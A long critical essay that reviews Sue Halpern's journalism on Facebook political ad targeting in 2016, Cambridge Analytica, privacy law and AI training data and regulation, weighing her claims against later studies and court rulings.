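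The campaign then ran A/B tests on a huge scale, showing two versions of an advertisement to similar people and keeping the one that did better. Gary Coby, the Republican National Committee's advertising director, said the campaign ran 40,000 to 50,000 variants a day, and 175,000 on the day of the third presidential debate. Halpern writes that this overturned the conventional wisdom, which she takes from the political scientist Eitan Hersh, that campaigns rarely want to send fifty messages to fifty segments of voters. I don't think it did, or at least these numbers don't show it, because many of the variants differed only in things like subtitles or whether the picture moved, so there may have been very few distinct political messages among them.

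Testing also saved money. Facebook sells advertising space by auction, and García Martínez explained that the auction favours advertisements people are likely to click, share or comment on. An advertiser whose material provokes a reaction gets more views for the same price. This rewards inflammatory advertisements even if nobody at Facebook prefers them.

The campaign also ran untargeted advertising. On election day it bought all the advertising space on YouTube and showed every visitor its videos, which ended with a polling-place finder. Oczkowski said hundreds of thousands of people used the finder.

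### Whether the advertisements kept Clinton voters at home

Facebook's "dark posts" are advertisements that only the chosen recipients can see. Facebook promoted them as a way to test versions of an advertisement without cluttering the advertiser's page. They also let a campaign attack an opponent without the opponent or the press noticing, so no one answers the attack.

Shortly before the election, a senior Trump official told Bloomberg that the campaign had "three major voter suppression operations under way". These targeted idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans in cities. One dark post was a cartoon that used Clinton's 1996 remark about "super predators", her term for certain young black men. The official said the campaign's modelling showed a dramatic effect on Clinton's turnout, and Halpern writes that the operations did have that effect.

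As evidence, she cites figures from David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. Clinton received about 70,000 fewer votes in Detroit than Obama had in 2012, and lost Michigan by 12,000. She received about 40,000 fewer votes than Obama had in Milwaukee County, and lost Wisconsin by 27,000. Turnout fell by 11 percent in the mostly African American precincts of Cuyahoga County, Ohio.

It is impossible to tell from these numbers alone why Clinton did badly. Some of the missing voters may have chosen another candidate, and others may have turned out in 2012 specifically for Obama. Wisconsin was also enforcing a voter identification law that had not applied in the 2012 presidential election. To isolate the effect of the advertisements, you would have to compare people who saw them with otherwise similar people who did not.

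Better evidence of what the Trump campaign intended emerged in 2020, when Channel 4 News' *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting* described a leaked campaign database that put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reported that the campaign called the Channel 4 report "fake news" and that an aide said the campaign had not used the material. CNN (2020) could not verify the data and quoted a Channel 4 journalist who thought the effect on voters "impossible to measure".

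Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues measured the effect of political advertising in a later election in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (2026), first released as a working paper in 2025. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the vote, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the advertisements targeted with tools such as Custom Audiences and Lookalike Audiences. That cut the presidential advertisements this group saw from 4.7 a week to 0.55, so it is a fairly direct test of the tools Halpern wrote about.

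The researchers found that neither kind of removal had a detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Trump, polarisation, political knowledge or donations. They also found no significantly different effect among Black and Hispanic participants. Using survey responses, they could rule out a change in turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points.

This result is strong evidence against large effects, but it does not show what happened in 2016. The estimate from official voting records was less precise than those from the surveys, and was consistent with anything from a 3.2-point fall in turnout to a 1.3-point rise. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect too small for the experiment to detect could have decided the state. The advertisements also differed from those of 2016. In 2020, 46 percent of the presidential advertisements on Facebook asked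 for donations, and campaigns mostly showed them to their own supporters. Allcott and colleagues add that their results cover only people who agreed to take part, and that advertising may matter more earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised contest.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, a related experiment, had people leave the platforms altogether for six weeks. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of advertisements, because people who leave Facebook lose much more than its advertisements.

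The study closest to Halpern's claim points the other way. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used an app that recorded the Facebook advertisements shown to thousands of volunteers in the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign. They identified 59,771 ads meant to discourage voting. According to Barncard's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, the most common kind called for an election boycott. The researchers then checked who had voted and weighted the groups to match on 35 characteristics. They estimated turnout at 65.9 percent among people who saw such ads and 67.8 percent among those who did not. The gap was much larger, though imprecisely measured, among non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states.

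I would treat this as suggestive. Advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote, in ways that the 35 characteristics miss. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they compared the exposed group with people who saw only other political advertisements, or with people who saw none. They also write that the effect amounts to 4.7 million votes nationally, but that number applies the 1.86 percent to the whole population, which is right only if every adult in the country saw the advertisements. The sponsors were groups that had not reported their activities to the election authorities, including Russia's Internet Research Agency. Nobody has measured the effect of the Trump campaign's own dark posts. Halpern had good evidence that the campaign tried to discourage Clinton's voters, but not that it succeeded.

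### Cambridge Analytica in The New Republic

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica's former research director, said publicly that the firm had taken the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The number turned out to be as high as 87 million. Later that year, in *How Political Campaigns Are Messing With Your Mind* in The New Republic, Halpern made the firm, which she had played down in 2017, her main example of the damage to free elections.

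Halpern still thought it impossible to know whether psychographics had helped Trump win. But she now described Cambridge Analytica as exploiting voters' anxieties, and did not repeat Oczkowski's denial that the firm had used psychographics for Trump. She also blamed it for trying to discourage Clinton's supporters from voting, which she had attributed in 2017 to Parscale and his team.

I think Halpern's argument improved between 2017 and 2018, although her account of the facts got worse. Her 2017 argument depended on the advertisements having worked. In 2018 she objected to the manipulation itself, because a campaign that uses people's data to frighten them or keep them from voting has stopped trying to convince them that its policies will serve them best. That objection can hold even if the manipulation fails. But campaigns tried to frighten voters long before Facebook, so the objection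 needs something more, such as the secrecy of dark posts or the lack of consent to the use of the data.

Judging campaigns by consent is awkward for Democrats because, as Halpern points out, Obama's campaign had also searched the Facebook data of supporters' friends and used records from cable television boxes to decide where to advertise. Zac Moffatt, who ran Mitt Romney's digital campaign in 2012, recalled that "we celebrated it". Halpern attributes the difference in reaction to a change in how Americans saw technology. She is probably right, but this means that much of the outrage depended on who had won.

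Halpern connects all this with surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy that profits by collecting data on people's behaviour and selling predictions based on it. On this view, political campaigns are customers for those predictions, as are insurers, colleges and courts.

### "The Known Known"

Halpern turned from elections to privacy law in "The Known Known", published in The New York Review of Books on 27 September 2018. She began the history in 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy". They were alarmed by portable cameras and newspapers that printed people's pictures without permission, and argued that new inventions required new rights.

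In 1928 the Supreme Court, where Brandeis was by then a justice, ruled in Olmstead v. United States that police did not need a warrant to tap a bootlegger's telephone, because they had not physically entered his property. Brandeis dissented. He predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce papers in court without taking them out of the drawer. Halpern thinks this perfectly anticipated the searching of e-mail and phones.

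Halpern does not mention that the Supreme Court followed Brandeis decades later. In 1967, in Katz v. United States, it abandoned the rule that a search requires physical intrusion. In June 2018, three months before her essay, it held in Carpenter v. United States that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company.

Halpern's main complaint is that police departments adopt devices such as licence-plate readers and fake phone towers before anyone regulates them, and that by the time a court rules, the police have often moved on to something more invasive. Cyrus Farivar, whose book *Habeas Data* she was reviewing, writes that police "will always push the limits until they are told to stop".

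She wrongly says that the number of Americans targeted under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had tripled in a year. Section 702 permits the targeting only of foreigners abroad, although it also captures messages from Americans in touch with them. The increase was instead in the number of phone records that the National Security Agency collected under a different power, which more than tripled from 151 million to 534 million.

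Halpern's best evidence about companies is what Facebook admitted after apologising for Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had said that it closed off this kind of access to users' data in 2014. Two months after the apology, it acknowledged that at least two hundred other apps had obtained users' data without their knowledge. It had also shared data with about sixty device makers, including the Chinese company Huawei, even when users had refused permission.

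The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows large fines. Halpern writes that Facebook moved 1.5 billion user profiles from Ireland to California to avoid it. More exactly, Facebook transferred legal responsibility for users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, so that those users could not claim rights under the GDPR. Users in Europe kept those rights. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending their data to the United States.

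In *Privacy's Blueprint*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that companies should build privacy into the design of their products, which the GDPR also requires. Halpern doubts this is feasible, given Facebook's behavior. But her own example supports Hartzog. Cambridge Analytica could reach 87 million people because Facebook had designed its platform to let an app read the profiles of its users' friends, and no privacy policy would have protected a friend who never saw the app. A design rule also doesn't depend on people understanding what they agree to, and most don't. Halpern's doubt is reasonable if compliance is voluntary, but much less so if a regulator can fine companies that break the rules.

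Halpern had little faith in Congress but ended with some hope for the states. Vermont had passed a law on data brokers, and California had given its residents the right to know what data companies held about them and to have it deleted. The states were the more promising route, and California's attorney general later used that state's privacy law against General Motors.

### "Apologize Later" and the law since

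Halpern reviewed two documentaries about Facebook in the 17 January 2019 issue of The New York Review of Books. She took her title from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who says in one of the films that it is more useful to make things happen and "apologize later" than to be careful and get nothing done. She thought this explained the pattern she had described in September. The New York Times had since reported that Facebook was still sharing user data, including private messages, with companies such as Netflix and Spotify, after repeatedly saying it had stopped.

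Halpern goes further and says that allowing divisive and false material on Facebook "was the plan". The advertising auction gives this claim some support, because Facebook earned more from whatever held people's attention. The company therefore profited from such material and had a reason to tolerate it, but this does not show that Facebook planned to allow it.

Facebook's new rules for political advertising required buyers to prove that they were American and to say who had paid. But ProPublica found a dozen ad campaigns in the names of companies that did not exist. Zuckerberg had told Congress that he supported the Honest Ads Act, which would have required disclosure by law, while his company lobbied against it.

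At the start of 2026 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for companies. The Federal Trade Commission relies mostly on its power over unfair or deceptive conduct and on narrower laws, such as those for children's data and credit reports, while the states have written their own rules. In October 2025 Facebook's parent company, which has been called Meta since 2021, announced that on 16 December it would begin using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to select advertisements, but people could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

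## How the critique of data collection carried over to artificial intelligence

Halpern's writing on artificial intelligence repeats many of the complaints in her privacy essays, though she rarely points out the connection.

### Automation and the value of data

"How Robots & Algorithms Are Taking Over" (The New York Review of Books, 2 April 2015) reviews *The Glass Cage*, Nicholas Carr's book on automation. Halpern begins with a 2013 report in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne examined about seven hundred occupations and concluded that machines could take over nearly half of American jobs within twenty years. But they estimated which jobs machines would be able to do, not how many people employers would replace.

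Halpern thinks work gives people an identity as well as wages, so they lose both when they lose work. She cites the economist Dean Baker, who noted that death rates among older men with steady jobs rose by 50 to 100 percent in the years just after they lost those jobs. This is a good answer to technology executives who expect automation to create a happy leisure class. However, those men lost their incomes while most people around them still had jobs, so their deaths are weaker evidence about a society in which nobody needs to work.

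Personal data hardly comes into that essay, but it is central to "Our Driverless Future", which The New York Review of Books published in November 2016. By then, Uber's self-driving cars were picking up passengers in Pittsburgh, with a person behind the wheel in case of trouble. In a passage excerpted on the blog Afflictor, Halpern argues that if people ride in shared fleets instead of buying cars, the companies with the best software will win. She argues that the best software will come from the best data, and that technology companies have been collecting data for years, "Google most of all".

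In Halpern's earlier essays, companies used data mainly to sell things to people or to judge them. In her writing on artificial intelligence, they use it to build machines that replace people. She quotes the critic Douglas Rushkoff as saying that Uber's drivers were the research and development for its driverless future. "The Coming Tech Autocracy" (The New York Review of Books, 7 November 2024) makes a similar point about copywriters, whose advertisements become examples for the software that takes over their work.

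Halpern may have been right that Google would win in driverless cars but wrong about why. Its sister company Waymo went on to run the first large driverless taxi service in the United States, while Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. But Waymo's software learned to drive mostly from recordings by its own cars and from simulations, not from people's search histories. Her argument fits language models much better, because they learn from the posts and articles that people had been putting online for years.

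### Text as training data

Training data is the text, images or records from which an AI model learns. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is trained on enormous quantities of text. It learns which words tend to follow others and uses those patterns to produce new text.

The New York Review of Books published Halpern's "The Human Costs of AI" on 21 October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, she wrote that AI depends on "dehumanizing extractive practices" that most people know nothing about. She took the idea from *Atlas of AI* by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who applies it to minerals and labour as well as data. Lithium for laptop and phone batteries comes from brine ponds in Nevada, and people who label images earn pennies per task.

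Crawford's example for data is the e-mail of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A federal regulator put employees' messages online, and researchers used them to train language software without the employees' consent. Crawford adds that the software picks up the habits of whoever wrote the text, and energy traders' e-mails are not a neutral sample of English.

The environmental complaint is new in Halpern's work. She cites a calculation that building and training a single language system emitted about five times as much carbon as an average American car does in its lifetime. That figure came from an exhaustive automated search for the best design, which used far more energy than an ordinary training run.

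Halpern returned to training data in *What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained* (2023), a New Yorker article about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia, journal articles, Reddit discussions, books and whatever else it could get, "typically without informing or compensating the creators". It would say only that it had trained GPT-4 on public data and data licensed from others, citing competition and safety. Halpern thinks this secrecy is dangerous because outsiders cannot check what biases or falsehoods a model has absorbed. In 2014 she had complained that people could not access the data that connected devices collected about them.

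Halpern exaggerates the amount of text used to train GPT-3. She writes that OpenAI trained it on 45 terabytes, or about ninety million novels, a comparison she got from GPT-4. The figure she gave in 2021, 570 gigabytes, was much closer. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of web text and kept about 570 gigabytes after filtering it, or a little over a million novels by the same comparison.

The same article describes the labour involved. According to Time, contractors in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. They earned no more than two dollars an hour and said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, although the outsourcing company disputed the numbers. In 2019, Halpern had reviewed a film about the people who remove such material from social media platforms.

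In the 2023 interview by Halpern and Bowen, Halpern finally connects AI training with her older complaint about data collection. She says people had been trading personal data for the use of the internet for so long that most no longer minded. When they found out that companies had trained language models on their posts, articles and books, they reacted with "a moment or two of outrage" and some lawsuits. Then, she says, they resigned themselves to it because they had lost control to the technology companies long before.

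In 2016 Halpern thought that people gave away their data mindlessly. Joseph Turow's surveys found something closer to resignation. But she has no survey about AI training, and the lawsuits suggest that some writers were not resigned.

### Whether training on a text is like profiling its author

A data broker wants information about a particular person because somebody will pay to sell that person something or to raise their insurance premium. A company that trains a model on a novel wants a model that writes well, not information about the novelist, and it would end up with almost the same model if any one writer's work were missing. Lenders don't treat the novelist any differently afterwards. On this view, the novelist may have lost income but not privacy, and the dispute is about copyright.

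The EFF argues that machine learning does not depend on copyright infringement, and that paying for training data would give each contributor a millionth of a penny per use, or less. The payment estimate is plausible. Suppose that a chatbot's answer is worth one cent and the company splits it equally among a billion works. Even at a billion answers a day, each work would earn $3.65 a year. Someone who wrote a long book would earn more if the company paid by the word, but most people would get almost nothing.

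The same puzzle appears in Halpern's 2013 essay, in which one person's data cost half a cent and the whole business was worth billions. The low price of each contribution is a good reason to doubt that individual payments would help much, but it does not justify a company taking the contribution without asking.

Halpern's articles contain two possible answers to the claim that training is harmless to the author. One is that models sometimes repeat what they learned. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) describes the lawsuit that the Authors Guild and a group of novelists filed against OpenAI in September 2023. They alleged that ChatGPT had at first quoted their books word for word, and Halpern notes that OpenAI later trained it to refuse. A model that can repeat a novel might also repeat a private e-mail, which would make training a privacy problem.

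Halpern's own experience suggested otherwise. When she asked GPT-4 to summarise her novel *Summer Hours at the Robbers Library*, it described Kit, the main character, as a man recently released from prison. Kit is a woman and a librarian. Either the model had not been trained on the book or it had retained very little of it.

Her other answer, from 2024, is that anyone can ask a model for something "in the style of" a particular writer, which makes that writer's work less valuable. This harm is serious, but because it is a loss of income, it supports a claim for compensation better than a claim about surveillance.

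American courts have so far treated training as a matter of copying. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission. Judge William Alsup compared Anthropic's training to teaching schoolchildren to write, but held that the company had no right to keep a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that such training would often be illegal, since machine-written books could flood the market. Alsup had rejected this argument, which is essentially Halpern's argument about style.

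On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the main question, about training generative AI, remains open, as The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI were still pending in November.

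These results mostly favour the AI companies on training. Anthropic paid because of where it got the books. Under Alsup's reasoning, an author whose book it had bought and scanned could not demand payment for its use in training or refuse to allow it. Halpern's complaint about consent is therefore better understood as an argument for changing the law. The rulings on books also do not settle what companies may do with people's posts and e-mails as personal data.

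### Faces, insurance claims and brain waves

Training is harder to separate from profiling when the data is a photograph of someone's face. Halpern wrote in 2021 that the databases used by American police included about 641 million driver's licence and identity photographs from 21 states. People photographed for a licence had not agreed to appear in a permanent police line-up. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched his licence photograph to a grainy picture of a shoplifter who, like him, was Black and heavyset.

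Halpern blames poor training data, and cites a study of three companies' systems that guessed the gender of faces. The systems were wrong about 1 percent of the time for white men, but between 21 and 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. The study does not measure the risk of a wrongful arrest, because guessing gender is a different task from identifying a suspect, but software trained mostly on white faces may do both badly.

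In other cases she describes profiling with newer software. Lemonade, an online insurer, boasted of collecting more than 1,600 data points on each customer and of looking for "non-verbal cues" of fraud in videos of people making claims. Halpern does not mention that Lemonade withdrew this statement after an outcry and denied rejecting claims on that basis. In 2024 she described a medical algorithm that used health care spending as a proxy for need, and so gave more care to white patients than to Black ones. She had raised the same problem in 2016, drawing on Cathy O'Neil's book.

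"The Bull's-Eye on Your Thoughts", published in The New York Review of Books in 2023, extended Halpern's argument to brain data. It reviewed *The Battle for Your Brain* by Nita Farahany, a law professor. A company called BrainCo had sold schools in China headsets that record electrical activity in the brain, to track whether pupils were paying attention. Workplace wellness programmes in the United States were adopting similar equipment, and medical privacy law often did not cover them. Their data could go to brokers and then to employers, insurers and colleges, the buyers Halpern had worried about all along.

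Farahany proposes a right to "cognitive liberty", which would include control over one's own brain data. Halpern likes the idea but objects that a right people can sign away will not protect them from a bad bargain, and Farahany also expects people to exchange brain data for services, as they did with their search histories. Although Halpern does not make the connection, the same objection applies to consent as a remedy for AI training, since a website can put permission to train in its terms of service.

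Halpern is more sceptical about what the data can show. In a second book, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron describes a patient who had grown distant from her friends, and imagines showing her that she had gone from fifty texts a day to none. Halpern asks whether a fall from five to none would mean that the patient was less ill. If not, the number adds little to knowing that she had stopped texting. The data could still show when she stopped, which might help a doctor. The start-up Mindstrong tried to diagnose depression from typing speed and scrolling, but eventually moved away from the method and closed in March 2023.

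Halpern wrote that American lawmakers had not anticipated the collection of brain data in any privacy law. Colorado and California amended their laws to cover it the following year.

### Who controls AI

Halpern compares AI companies with Facebook in *Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How* (2023). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that regulation was essential. One senator called this historic, but Halpern recalls that Zuckerberg had said much the same after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while Facebook paid lobbyists to prevent regulation. Altman suggested a new agency to license powerful models. Halpern thinks this could be self-serving, because OpenAI had developed its own models without a licence and its smaller competitors would need one.

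Halpern suggested that OpenAI withdraw its models until they could no longer manipulate voters or spread misinformation. Any software that writes persuasive prose can do both, so this would amount to a permanent ban.

Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) cited the headline of Halpern's article as an example of coverage that excuses Congress. It argued that many of the politicians discussing regulation owned shares in the companies concerned. The criticism fits the headline better than the article, which ends by saying that the lawmakers had missed their moment. But Halpern does not mention the shares, which would have helped her explain why they missed it.

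By 2024 Halpern blamed money and the courts, as well as slowness, for the lack of AI regulation. Ipsos polls found that more than 70 percent of Americans wanted safety standards for AI and that 83 percent did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly. A group backed by Silicon Valley billionaires was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. The Supreme Court had also reduced the agencies' power to interpret the laws they enforce. She concludes that a functional government might regulate AI, but that "we in the United States do not have such a government".

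Halpern reviews several remedies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants companies to get consent for training data, pay for it and accept liability for harm. Verity Harding, formerly of Google DeepMind, suggests an international body like the one that manages internet addresses. Halpern prefers a proposal from the law professor Chinmayi Sharma to license AI engineers as states license doctors. She says this would bypass the companies and need no new bureaucracy, but it is hard to see how, because somebody would have to make the licences compulsory and punish people who work without one, as the government does in medicine.

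Events since then have partly confirmed Halpern's pessimism. Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. But in May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Halpern had complained that no federal law did this. Although she had put her hopes for privacy in the states in 2018, she also overlooked a California law signed about six weeks before the date of her essay on AI. Starting in January 2026, the law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

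Halpern has written very little about AI systems escaping human control. In 2021 she called the fear that they would outwit people "the stuff of science fiction". Drawing on the computer scientist Erik Larson, she argued that each system could do only one kind of task, so software that composed music could not drive a car. Two years later she described chatbots that wrote songs and computer code, summarised contracts and passed the bar exam. Models have become much more general since, and that argument no longer works.

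In December 2023 Halpern quoted the open letter in which more than a thousand technologists asked for a six-month pause in AI development. One of its questions was whether to risk losing control of civilisation. She wrote that "these were not theoretical concerns", but her examples were fraudulent e-mails, malicious software and lost jobs, none of which involves a system that its makers cannot control.

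Halpern's 2024 essay warns that a few rich men will control AI and use their money and power to decide what is best for everyone else. A government too weak to make a company disclose its training data would also struggle to make it prove that its models are under control, but Halpern does not make that argument.
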